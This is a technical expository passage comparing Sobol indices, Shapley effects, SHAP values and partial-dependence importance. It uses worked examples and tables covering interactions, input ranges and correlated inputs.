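Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, gives the first column and the last two columns of the table, and credits the 1/k factor to Art Owen.

Fumagalli and colleagues describe a similar scale for single predictions. An input's pure effect is what it adds when no other input is present, and its full effect is what it adds when all the others are. A partial effect, such as the SHAP value, averages over the cases in between. The mean squared pure effect is the numerator of S_i, and the mean squared full effect is the numerator of T_i. The mean squared SHAP value is therefore the natural middle term between the two Sobol indices, although hardly anyone reports it. Squaring the entries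 in a table of SHAP values and averaging them for each input gives this value.

The fractions never fall from left to right, so for every input

S_i ≤ E(φ_i²) / Var(f) ≤ Sh_i ≤ T_i

Unlike Shapley effects, mean squared SHAP values do not add up to the prediction variance. Each of the k inputs in an interaction receives 1/k² of the interaction's variance, so together they receive only 1/k of it. In the running example, f = a·x1 + x2·x3 with a = 0.6, the mean squared SHAP values are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 0.86, while the prediction variance is 1.36.

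### Why SHAP importance can count even less

SHAP importance averages the absolute SHAP value, not its square. A mean absolute value is never larger than the square root of the mean square, so

SHAP importance of input i ≤ √( Σ V_u / |u|² )

The two sides are equal only if the credit has the same size at every point, as it does in the running example.

SHAP importance also has a lower limit. Averaging the SHAP value of X_i over the other inputs, with X_i held fixed, leaves only the main effect f_i, because every interaction averages to zero. The average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average, so SHAP importance is at least the mean absolute main effect. Interactions can raise it above that level, but they need not.

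Adding a main effect for x2 to the running example shows how this happens:

f = a·x1 + b·x2 + x2·x3

The SHAP value of x2 is x2·(b + x3/2). Its mean absolute value, the SHAP importance of x2, is always the larger of |b| and 1/2. With b = 0.6, the absolute value is 1.1 when x3 is +1 and 0.1 when x3 is −1, so the mean is 0.6, the same as without the interaction. With b = 0.2, the absolute values are 0.7 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.5, the same as with the interaction alone. The root mean square of the SHAP values, √(b² + 1/4), depends on both b and the interaction, and is 0.78 when b = 0.6.

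An interaction thus raises an input's SHAP importance only if it is strong enough to reverse the sign of the input's SHAP value at some points. Palar and colleagues say that averaged SHAP detects relationships that partial-dependence importance overlooks. This is true for an input with no main effect, but when an input has a strong main effect, a large interaction can leave its SHAP importance unchanged.

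### The thresholds of the running example

In the running example without the extra term, x1 has a main effect with variance a² and no interactions, while x2 has no main effect and takes part in one pair interaction with variance 1. Therefore x1 ranks above x2 whenever a² exceeds the fraction in the table for k = 2. The condition is a > 0 for partial-dependence importance, a > 0.5 for SHAP importance, a > 0.707 for Shapley effects and a > 1 for total Sobol indices.

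Each cell below gives the score of x1 followed by the score of x2. Input x3 always has the same score as x2.

| a | Partial-dependence importance | SHAP importance | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.138, 0.431 | 0.138, 0.862 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.265, 0.368 | 0.265, 0.735 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.390, 0.305 | 0.390, 0.610 |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 0 | 1.2, 0.5 | 0.590, 0.205 | 0.590, 0.410 |

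At a = 0.4, only partial-dependence importance ranks x1 first. SHAP importance also does so at 0.6, the Shapley effect at 0.8 and the total index at 1.2. All of these values are correct, and a larger sample would not make the rankings agree.

The thresholds for SHAP importance and Shapley effects fall when more inputs take part in the interaction. If f = a·x1 + x2·x3·x4·x5, the interaction still has variance 1, but four inputs share it. Input x1 then passes x2 at a = 0.25 under SHAP importance, at 0.5 under Shapley effects and still at 1 under total indices. For an interaction among k such inputs, the three thresholds are 1/k, 1/√k and 1. With ten inputs in the interaction, x1 leads the SHAP ranking once the standard deviation of its term exceeds a tenth of the interaction's.

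Unlike the variance-based thresholds, the SHAP threshold also depends on the shape of the input distributions. Iooss and Prieur study the same formula with a = 1 and normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are independent and have standard deviation 1, the interaction again has variance 1, and all three total indices are 0.5, as expected at the threshold of a = 1. Each input has a mean absolute value of 0.798, so the SHAP importance of x1 is 0.798·a and that of x2 is 0.798²/2 = 0.318. Input x1 therefore passes x2 at a = 0.40 instead of 0.5.

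### When two inputs change places

The same reasoning works for any two inputs A and B. Suppose that all the interactions in a model are pairs. The score of an input is then its main-effect variance plus w times the variance of its interactions, where w is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 depending on the measure. If A has the larger main effect and B the larger interactions, they change places at

w* = (main effect of A − main effect of B) / (interactions of B − interactions of A)

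where every term is a variance. Measures with w below w* put A first, and measures with w above it put B first. In the running example w* is a².

For such a model it follows that if the first-order and total indices put A above B, so do the Shapley effect and the mean squared SHAP value, because each score changes along a straight line as w goes from 0 to 1. Analysts who compute both Sobol indices and find that they agree might take the ranking as settled. With interactions of different sizes, it isn't. Consider

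f = 0.3·x1 + x1·x3·x4·x5 + 0.2·x2 + 0.9·x2·x6

with all inputs +1 or −1 with equal chance. The indices below are variances, before division by the prediction variance.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index × Var(f) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Total index × Var(f) | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Shapley effect × Var(f) | 0.34 | 0.445 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.153 | 0.243 |
| SHAP importance | 0.3 | 0.45 |

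Both Sobol indices rank x1 above x2, but all three Shapley measures rank x2 above x1. The interaction involving x1 has the larger variance, but x1 shares it with three other inputs, while x2 shares its interaction with only one.

### The Ishigami function

The Ishigami function, which the earlier sections used for single measures, shows the conflict in a model with continuous inputs:

f = sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

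Each input is uniform between −π and π. The average of sin² x2 is 1/2 and the average of 0.1·x3⁴ is 0.1·π⁴/5 = 1.948. Holding inputs fixed and averaging over the rest gives

- f_0 = 3.5
- f_1 = 2.948·sin x1
- f_2 = 7·sin² x2 − 3.5 = −3.5·cos 2x2
- f_13 = (0.1·x3⁴ − 1.948)·sin x1

The other components are zero. Both sin x1 and cos 2x2 have variance 1/2, so the variances of f_1 and f_2 are 2.948²/2 = 4.346 and 3.5²/2 = 6.125. The variance of 0.1·x3⁴ is 6.747, and the interaction has half that variance, 3.374. The three variances add up to 13.84.

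| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 |
| Partial-dependence importance | 2.08 | 2.47 | 0 |
| SHAP importance | 1.88 | 2.23 | 0.66 |
| Root mean squared SHAP value | 2.28 | 2.47 | 0.92 |
| Shapley effect | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 |
| Total index | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 |

Only the total index ranks x1 first. The main-effect variance of x2 exceeds that of x1 by 1.779, but x1 also has an interaction with variance 3.374. If a measure credits x1 with a fraction w of that interaction variance, x1 overtakes x2 when w exceeds w* = 1.779/3.374 = 0.527. The Shapley effect uses w = 0.5, so it still ranks x2 first, but the gap of 0.006 is small enough that sampling error could obscure it.

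Input x3 scores zero on the first-order index and partial-dependence importance, but clearly above zero on every other measure. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) plots the output against x3 and shows that the mean output stays level as x3 changes.

SHAP importance and partial-dependence importance give x1 and x2 not only the same order but the same ratio, 0.842. The credit of x1 is

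φ_1 = f_1 + f_13/2 = (1.974 + 0.05·x3⁴)·sin x1

and the factor in brackets is never negative. The interaction with x3 therefore never reverses the credit's sign, and the SHAP importance of x1 is the same 1.88 that its main effect alone would give. Nearly half of the total index of x1 comes from an interaction that has no influence on its SHAP importance.

The ranking depends on the coefficient 7, which is a convention. If we replace 7 with c, x2 overtakes x1 as c rises past 5.90 under partial-dependence importance and SHAP importance, 6.95 under Shapley effects and 7.86 under total indices. Goda gives closed formulas for the variance-based measures for any choice of the two coefficients, which makes their rankings easy to check.

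A conflict this small can also change when a trained model replaces the formula. In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) trained three kinds of model on 1,000 random points from this function and estimated first-order indices from the variance of their partial-dependence curves, using a grid of quantiles. The averages over 500 repetitions were as follows.

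| Input | Exact | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.335 | 0.432 |
| x2 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.426 | 0.380 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

Vannucci concludes that the estimates recover the correct ranking for all three models, but the random forest incorrectly ranks x1 first. More training data markedly improved the neural network and the boosted trees, while the forest kept a moderate bias. The forest probably smooths away part of the faster oscillation in x2. If so, its partial-dependence scores describe the forest correctly but misrank the inputs' influence on the true function.

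### How the input range creates and removes interactions

The size of a formula's interaction depends on the ranges of its inputs. For f = x1·x2 with independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, averaging over x2 leaves x1/2. The main effect of x1 is therefore (x1 − 1/2)/2, with variance 1/48, and the main effect of x2 has the same variance. The interaction is (x1 − 1/2)·(x2 − 1/2), with variance 1/144. The total variance is 3/144 + 3/144 + 1/144 = 7/144, so the interaction accounts for 1/7 of it.

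If the inputs to the same formula range from −1 to 1 instead, both have mean 0, so both main effects vanish and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

For two inputs with the same mean m and standard deviation s, each main effect has variance m²s² and the interaction has variance s⁴, so the interaction's share is

s² / (2m² + s²)

For a product of two inputs, the interaction's share of the output variance is large if the inputs vary a lot compared with their means and tiny if they vary little. For inputs between 9 and 11, the share is about 0.2%, and the product is almost exactly a sum of two linear functions, one for each input.

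The same holds for a structural engineering formula that Goda analyses. It gives the buckling strength of a steel plate as a product of three factors in six inputs, such as width, thickness and yield stress. Although the factors are multiplied, the first-order and total indices were practically equal for every input. The standard deviations of the inputs are only 3% to 12% of their means. For two inputs at 12%, the interaction share formula above gives 0.7%.

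Changing the inputs' range can therefore reverse a ranking. In the example f = x1·x2 + 0.4·x3, all three inputs share one range. Each cell gives the score of x1, followed by the score of x3.

| Range of all inputs | Partial-dependence importance | SHAP importance | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.144, 0.115 | 0.125, 0.1 | 0.448, 0.215 |
| −1 to 1 | 0, 0.231 | 0.125, 0.2 | 0.676, 0.324 |

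On the range from 0 to 1, all three measures rank x1 first. On the wider range, partial-dependence importance and SHAP importance rank x3 first, but the total Sobol index does not. An engineer who widens the design range as a precaution may therefore cause the measures to disagree.

Narrowing an input's range can also make the measures agree on which input matters most. If x3 in the Ishigami function ranges only from −2 to 2, the interaction accounts for about 1% of the variance, and x2 ranks first under every measure, with a total Sobol index of 0.86 against 0.14 for x1.

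An input can have a linear term in the model and still have no main effect. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the components of the model β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β12·x1·x2 for two normally distributed inputs. For independent inputs of any distribution, the slope of x1's main effect is β1 + β12·μ2, where μ2 is the mean of x2, so the main effect is zero when the two terms cancel. For example, in f = x1 − 2·x1·x2 with x2 uniform between 0 and 1, the coefficient of x1 is 1, but the partial-dependence curve of x1 is flat.

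Shifting an input's zero point, for example by measuring temperature in Celsius instead of kelvin, changes the coefficients in the formula but not the variance of any component, because the input distribution shifts by the same amount. The functional ANOVA decomposition is therefore a safer guide to interactions than the coefficient of a product term in a regression.

### Tools for pairs of inputs

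When rankings conflict, the usual next step is to find the interaction responsible. The gap between an input's first-order and total index gives a first indication. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) interprets a large gap as a sign of strong interactions and a small one as a sign of none. However, the gap doesn't identify which inputs interact with each other. In the Ishigami function, the gap is 0.244 for both x1 and x3 and 0 for x2, so the only possible pair is x1 and x3, but with ten inputs there are 45 possible pairs.

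#### Second-order indices and interaction graphs

The second-order Sobol index is the share of the variance due to the interaction between two inputs. For the Ishigami function, S_13 is 0.244 and the indices of the other two pairs are 0. Adding S_13 to S_1 raises x1 from 0.314 to 0.558, which puts it above x2 and accounts for the whole conflict between the rankings. If the first-order and second-order indices of all inputs add up to nearly 1, interactions among three or more inputs are negligible, and w* can predict how the variance-based measures rank any two inputs.

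*Plots for XAI* (Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt, 2025) uses a related quantity, the total interaction index. It is the variance of all components that contain both inputs of a pair, including interactions among three or more inputs. Estimating it takes four model runs per sample: one at a random point, one with x_i replaced by another random value, one with x_j replaced, and one with both replaced. Subtracting the second and third predictions from the first and adding the fourth gives zero unless the two inputs interact. The index is the mean square of this result, divided by 4.

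In the running example, the combination for x2 and x3 is the change in x2 times the change in x3. Each change has a mean square of 2, so the result is 2·2/4 = 1, the variance of the interaction. For the Ishigami function, Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt used a design of 100 points and obtained 3.13 for the pair x1 and x3, where the exact value is 3.37, and 0 for the other two pairs. They draw the results as a graph with a node for each input, sized by its main effect, and a line for each interaction, which is thicker when the interaction is stronger.

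#### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values work on single predictions. For a pair of inputs i and j, the value is

φ_ij = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 2)! / (2·(d − 1)!) · ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) + v(S) )

The sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither input. The bracketed term is the worth that the two inputs jointly add to S beyond the sum of what each adds alone. The factor 1/2 splits this interaction equally between φ_ij and φ_ji. Subtracting all of an input's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves the diagonal term, φ_ii, which users read as the input's own effect.

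At the point (1, 1, 1) of the running example with a = 0.6, the bracket for x2 and x3 is 1 for both coalitions. Each coalition has weight 1/4, so φ_23 = 1/2. The interaction values form a table in which each row sums to one input's SHAP value.

| Input | With x1 | With x2 | With x3 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

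The additive model 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 has the same SHAP importances, but all of its values lie on the diagonal, so the two models have different tables. Averaging the absolute entries over many predictions gives a global version. For the Ishigami function, the entry for x1 and x3 averages 0.66, which is the entire SHAP importance of x3. In a three-input test where x2 and x3 affect the output only through each other, Palar and colleagues found that the pairwise SHAP score, the second-order index and a pairwise partial-dependence score all identified that pair.

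If the model has only main effects and pair interactions, the SHAP interaction value φ_ij is half the component f_ij, and the diagonal term is exactly the main effect. This no longer holds when three or more inputs interact. For independent inputs, a component among k inputs contributes 1/(2(k − 1)) of itself to each pair of its members, and the diagonal term is whatever remains of the input's SHAP value. In f = x1·x2·x3, where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, each SHAP value at (1, 1, 1) is 1/3, each interaction value is 1/4 and each diagonal term is −1/6. The model has no main effects or pair interactions, but a reader would infer from these values that every input lowers the prediction by itself and that every pair interacts. The first- and second-order Sobol indices are all 0, which is accurate, and because they sum to less than 1, a reader can tell that there is a larger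 interaction.

Several alternatives divide larger interactions differently. One of them, Faith-Shap, fits single-input and pair values so that their sums match the worth of every coalition as closely as possible. In a model with no interactions larger than pairs, it assigns each component whole instead of splitting the pairs in half. For the Ishigami function, the exact mean absolute values are then 1.88 for x1, 2.23 for x2, 0 for x3 and 1.33 for the pair x1 and x3. From 100 points, Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt estimated these as 1.88, 2.23, 0.24 and 1.34. They also estimated 0.15 for each of the two pairs that do not interact, so small pairwise values from 100 points are not evidence of an interaction.

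#### Pairs in fairness checks

Sometimes the joint effect of two inputs is the main quantity of interest. In a study of automated decisions about people, *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, Ruess (2024) recalls a lawsuit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, all of them white. A model can treat women and men alike on average, and ethnic groups alike on average, and still disadvantage one combination of gender and ethnicity. The two inputs would then resemble x2 and x3 in the running example, with first-order indices and partial-dependence scores near zero.

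For pairs of inputs such as gender and ethnicity in a lending model, Ruess proposes limiting the Shapley-Owen effect, which extends the Shapley effect to groups of inputs. If all inputs are independent, 1/(k − 1) of the variance from an interaction among k inputs counts towards each pair in it, so an interaction between only two inputs counts in full. These fractions don't hold for dependent inputs, and gender and ethnicity are rarely independent of a lending model's other inputs.

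#### What a pairwise value leaves open

An interaction value measures the strength and sign of an interaction at one point, but different mechanisms can produce the same value. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two logical rules for inputs x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The AND rule predicts 1 if both inputs are 1, and the OR rule predicts 1 if at least one is.

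The SHAP value of x1 is 1/8 and its interaction value with x2 is −1/8 both for AND at the point (1, 0) and for OR at the point (1, 1). Changing x1 alone has no effect at either point, because x2 = 0 already fixes the prediction at 0 under AND, and x2 = 1 already fixes it at 1 under OR. Someone hoping to change the outcome would need to know which of these applies.

Oh distinguishes the two cases by also measuring what the remaining inputs achieve without x1, and calls the first "gated" and the second "redundant". Across eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of input pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. One can compute the same labels from Shapley interaction values with about the same accuracy, as long as one adds the credit of the remaining inputs.

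## Correlated inputs

The identities that link the three measures all assume independent inputs, but inputs in observational data are almost always correlated. Correlation breaks the identities in two ways. Conditioning on one input changes the distribution of the others, so the conditional mean prediction can differ from the partial dependence function. The components of the functional ANOVA decomposition also become correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the prediction variance.

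### Two ways to average over the other inputs

To estimate the average predicted price of a house with a living area of 300 square metres, the partial-dependence function sets the area to 300 in every row of the data, including the rows of one-bathroom cottages, and averages the predictions. The conditional average, E(f | X_i = 300), covers only houses of about that size, most of which have several bathrooms. If the model predicts a higher price for each bathroom, the conditional average is higher because it also reflects these houses' additional bathrooms. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) makes the same distinction between the partial-dependence curve and the M plot, a curve of conditional averages that includes the influence of correlated inputs.

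The first-order Sobol index uses the conditional average, while partial-dependence importance uses the partial-dependence function. With correlated inputs these functions differ, so I_i² no longer equals S_i · Var(f) and the two measures can rank inputs differently. SHAP has both a marginal version, which draws the absent inputs from their overall distribution, and a conditional version, which draws them from their distribution given the values of the present inputs.

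Marginal averaging keeps the correlations among the absent inputs, so it differs from treating all inputs as independent. For example, if f = x1·x2·x3, where x2 and x3 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8 and x1 is independent of both, the partial-dependence function of x1 is 0.8·x1. Under the product distribution, it is flat. The sampling procedure for Sobol indices in the earlier section draws every column independently, so it returns the indices of the product distribution, whatever the correlations in the data.

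### A model that does not use one of its inputs

Let f = x1, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The model does not use x2. Given x2, the input x1 has mean 0.8·x2 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the same holds with the inputs swapped. The prediction variance is 1.

The partial-dependence function of x1 is a straight line with slope 1, so the partial-dependence importance of x1 is 1. Changing x2 alone does not change any prediction, so its curve is flat and its importance is 0. Marginal SHAP also assigns 0 to x2 at every point and the whole prediction to x1. The SHAP importance of x1 is 0.80, the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable.

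Sobol indices use conditional averages. Knowing x1 determines the prediction, so S_1 = 1. Knowing x2 changes the average prediction to 0.8·x2, which has variance 0.64, so S_2 = 0.64. The total index of each input is the share of variance that remains once the other input is known, so T_1 = 0.36 and T_2 = 0.

An input's Shapley effect is the additional variance it explains, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Input x1 explains a variance of 1 if it is added first and 0.36 if it is added after x2, so its Shapley effect is 0.68. Input x2 explains 0.64 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after x1, so its Shapley effect is 0.32.

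Conditional SHAP applies the same two orders to a single prediction. x2 contributes 0.8·x2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after x1, so its credit is the average, 0.4·x2. The rest, x1 − 0.4·x2, goes to x1. The credits have standard deviations of 0.4 for x2 and 0.72 for x1, and multiplying these by 0.798 gives SHAP importances of 0.32 and 0.58.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-dependence importance | 1 | 0 |
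| Marginal SHAP importance | 0.80 | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Conditional SHAP importance | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The two values of 0.32 agree only by coincidence. At a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley effect of x2 would be 0.125 and its conditional SHAP importance would be 0.20.

For x1 the total index is now below the first-order index, and the first-order indices add up to more than the total indices (1.64 against 0.36). Neither can happen with independent inputs. Both indices for x1 are correct, because learning x1 first removes all the variance, while learning it after x2 removes only 0.36 of it. The gap between the two indices therefore no longer measures interactions.

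The decomposition fails in the same way. Computing its components from conditional averages gives f_1 = x1, f_2 = 0.8·x2 and f_12 = −0.8·x2. These still sum to x1, but the decomposition now contains an interaction even though the model has a single term, and the variances of the components, 1, 0.64 and 0.64, add up to 2.28 instead of 1. Owen and Prieur show that the components are correlated in this way for linear models of two correlated normal inputs in general.

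### Describing the function or describing the data

Researchers disagree about whether x2 should get any credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the best argument that it should not. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers given to the algorithm as inputs. These inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the real world. To find the effect of one input, we set its value and leave the others with their usual distribution, and the expected output is then exactly the marginal average. In the example, observing a high x2 suggests that x1 is also high, but setting x2 to a high value doesn't change the output.

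Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that approximating the conditional average more closely makes the measure worse.

Conditional SHAP satisfies the null-player property even though it credits x2, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains. The property concerns the game, not the function f, and in the conditional game x2 adds something when it joins first. A reader who sees the credit may still wrongly conclude that f responds to x2. In the paper's linear model of diabetes, 7 of the 10 inputs have no effect on the prediction, and any of them could receive credit through correlation.

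The argument for conditional averages starts from a different purpose, learning about the data. Someone who studies genes or house prices often cares little about one particular fitted function, because many functions fit about equally well. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. At every position in the ranking, conditional SHAP importance had recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP importance. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and marginal SHAP then gives the dropped genes zero importance.

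However, part of that advantage comes from the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads coefficients across correlated genes, even marginal SHAP divided credit among those genes.

They also tested the opposite case, a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant they set the highest-ranked inputs, up to ten, to their average values and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. Marginal SHAP rankings produced a much larger fall. The test's design almost guarantees this result, because an input's marginal SHAP credit in a linear model is exactly the change from setting that input to its mean. Still, the test shows that an applicant who wants a different decision from this model should look at the marginal credits.

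#### The cost of marginal averages

Marginal averaging evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. In the example, when x1 is 2, x2 has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, so it is negative in fewer than 0.4% of real cases, but marginal averaging uses a negative x2 half of the time. Mase and colleagues list impossible combinations, such as people who finished high school before they were born, or patients with systolic blood pressure below their diastolic pressure.

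Evaluating the model on artificial combinations of inputs does no harm when f = x1, but a trained model can behave arbitrarily where it had no data. Suppose training leaves an artefact that adds 10 to the prediction whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 2.5. With a correlation of 0.8, about one row in 13,000 meets this condition. The first-order and total Sobol indices all stay within 0.01 of their values in the table. Partial-dependence importance rises from 0 to 1.05 for x2 and from 1 to 1.45 for x1, because the difference exceeds 2.5 in 7.7% of the artificial combinations.

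Marginal averages are reasonable for debugging, because the function does depend on x2 at these artificial points and whoever debugs the model would want to know. They are not reasonable for explaining the decisions the model makes about real people. Mase and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this weakness, in which an algorithm that is unfair on real data can pass as fair under SHAP because of its predictions at artificial points.

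Permutation importance shuffles one input's column and records how much accuracy the model loses. In earlier simulations, this score overstated the influence of correlated inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes this fault to the same kind of extrapolation.

#### The cost of conditional averages

Conditional measures credit inputs that the model does not use, and the credit each input receives depends on which inputs the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other inputs, although the model had not changed.

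An input and an exact copy of it have equal Shapley effects, whichever of them the model uses. If the correlation in the example were 1, x1 and x2 would each have a Shapley effect of 0.5. Owen and Prieur accept equal effects even in an extreme case, f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2 with x1 always equal to 1,000,000·x2. They find this reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone. The equal split is a drawback for debugging. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that marginal values can show whether a model uses weight or BMI, while conditional values tend to split the credit between them.

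The same property can be the reason to choose conditional measures. A lender's model may exclude a protected attribute but still rely on it through correlated inputs, and conditional credit for that attribute is a warning sign. Mase and colleagues use conditional credit this way to study race in COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending without using race as an input.

A zero therefore means different things under the two versions. If the marginal version gives an input zero for every prediction, the function does not respond to that input at any of the combinations used in the averages, including artificial ones. Conversely, *Null importance* (2026) notes that, for Shapley values in general, an input that adds nothing once all the others are present can still contribute to smaller coalitions and receive credit for that.

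Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats the choice between the marginal and conditional versions as unsettled and regards them as measuring different quantities. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. The older path-dependent version is not fully conditional, because it gives no credit to an input that no tree splits on, however strongly that input correlates with the others.

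### Full and independent Sobol indices

One remedy keeps Sobol indices but separates the information an input shares with the others from the information it alone carries. Mara and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) describes it. The Rosenblatt transform replaces the correlated inputs with independent variables, one at a time. The first variable carries all the information in the first input, the second carries only what the second input adds to the first, and so on. Once the model is written as a function of these variables, the ordinary Sobol indices apply.

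The result depends on the order of the inputs, so the method computes indices with each input in first and in last position. Putting an input first gives its full indices, which include everything it shares with the others, while putting it last gives its independent indices, which include only what the others leave unexplained. In the example with x2 first, x1 = 0.8·x2 + 0.6·z, where z is standard normal and independent of x2, so the prediction variance splits into 0.64 for x2 and 0.36 for z.

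| Input | Full first-order | Full total | Independent first-order | Independent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| x2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary first-order index is the full first-order index, and the ordinary total index is the independent total index. T_1 can be smaller than S_1 because they come from different orders. Within either order, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index. For x2, an independent total of 0 means f can be computed without it, and a full total of 0.64 means x2 still predicts the output well.

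Estimating all four indices takes 4dN model runs, or 40,000 for ten inputs and 1,000 samples. The transform also requires the distribution of each input given the ones before it, which is harder to obtain than the model runs when it must be estimated from data alone.

### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

Shapley effects need no new definition. They are never negative and they add up to 1 for any input distribution. Iooss and Prieur worked out what correlation does to them in a linear model with two normal inputs. Let b1 and b2 be the coefficients multiplied by the inputs' standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation. Then

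Var(f) = b1² + 2ρ·b1·b2 + b2²

S_1 · Var(f) = (b1 + ρ·b2)²

T_1 · Var(f) = b1²·(1 − ρ²)

Sh_1 · Var(f) = b1²·(1 − ρ²/2) + ρ·b1·b2 + b2²·ρ²/2

Exchanging b1 and b2 gives the formulas for x2. The Shapley effect is halfway between the first-order and total indices, so it lies between them even when the total index is smaller. Iooss and Prieur call this the sandwich effect.

Negative correlation can make an input's first-order index zero even when the model uses that input. With b1 = 1, b2 = 2 and ρ = −0.5, a rise in x1 comes with an average fall in x2 that cancels its effect, so S_1 = 0. The total index of x1 is 0.25 and its Shapley effect is 0.125, while its partial-dependence importance is 1, half that of x2. This is the reverse of the example with f = x1, where an input the model does not use had a nonzero first-order index.

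When inputs are correlated and the model has interactions, the sandwich effect can fail, so an input's first-order and total Sobol indices cannot be relied on to bound its Shapley effect. For f = x1 + x2·x3 with standard normal inputs and a correlation between x1 and x3 only, the Shapley effect of x3 exceeds both of its Sobol indices when the correlation is between 0.655 and 0.775 in absolute value. At a correlation of 0.7, the first-order index is 0.245, the total index is 0.255 and the Shapley effect is 0.291.

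Direct estimation takes many model runs. Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 for the Ishigami function, which has three inputs, with x1 and x3 correlated. They also tried a Gaussian process surrogate, which gave satisfactory estimates when fitted to 200 runs but quickly lost accuracy when fitted to 100 or 50.

### Using only observed rows

Mase and colleagues avoid artificial points with a method called cohort Shapley. A coalition's worth is the average prediction over the observed rows that resemble the explained row on the coalition's inputs, minus the overall average. The method doesn't run the model, so it can be applied to a table of predictions from a proprietary algorithm such as COMPAS.

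One example uses three inputs that are 0 or 1 and the model f = x1 − 2·x2, which does not use x3. If all eight combinations are equally common, x3 gets no credit at the point (0, 0, 0). If the combination (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and the other seven are equally common, the credits at the same point are −0.55 for x1, 0.95 for x2 and 0.03 for x3. The missing combination makes the inputs dependent, so x3 carries a little information about the prediction.

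The user must decide which rows count as similar, and the cohorts shrink quickly as the coalition grows. If "similar" means among the nearest tenth of the rows on each input, a coalition of three independent inputs leaves one row in 1,000.

One compromise is to set inputs by hand but average only over points close to the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tests this on the model f = x1 with increasingly correlated inputs. As the correlation rises, the credit given to x2, which the model does not use, changes much less than it does under conditional SHAP. The results depend on which points the user counts as close to the data.

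### The generalised functional ANOVA

The remaining remedy is to change the decomposition itself. When the inputs are independent, any two components are uncorrelated. The generalised functional ANOVA relaxes this condition, requiring only that each component be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. The main effects of x1 and x2 may therefore correlate with each other, but the interaction f_12 may not correlate with any function of x1 alone or x2 alone.

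In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues proved that exactly one such decomposition exists under two conditions. No group of inputs may be an exact function of another group, and the dependence between groups must stay short of a degenerate limit, which they define through the largest correlations between functions of the groups. The two normal inputs in the example meet both conditions. Older versions of the result required a lower bound on the joint density, but Owen and Prieur pointed out that this requirement fails for any correlated normal inputs.

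This proof gave no explicit formulas for the components. In May 2026, Ferrere and colleagues gave them for continuous inputs on a bounded box, provided that the joint density is bounded above and stays above some positive number. For each set of inputs, they multiply Legendre polynomials, one per input, and divide the product by the joint density of those inputs. When such a function is multiplied by any function of only some of those inputs and averaged, the density cancels, and the polynomial of an input that the second function lacks integrates to zero. The two functions are therefore uncorrelated, as the definition requires.

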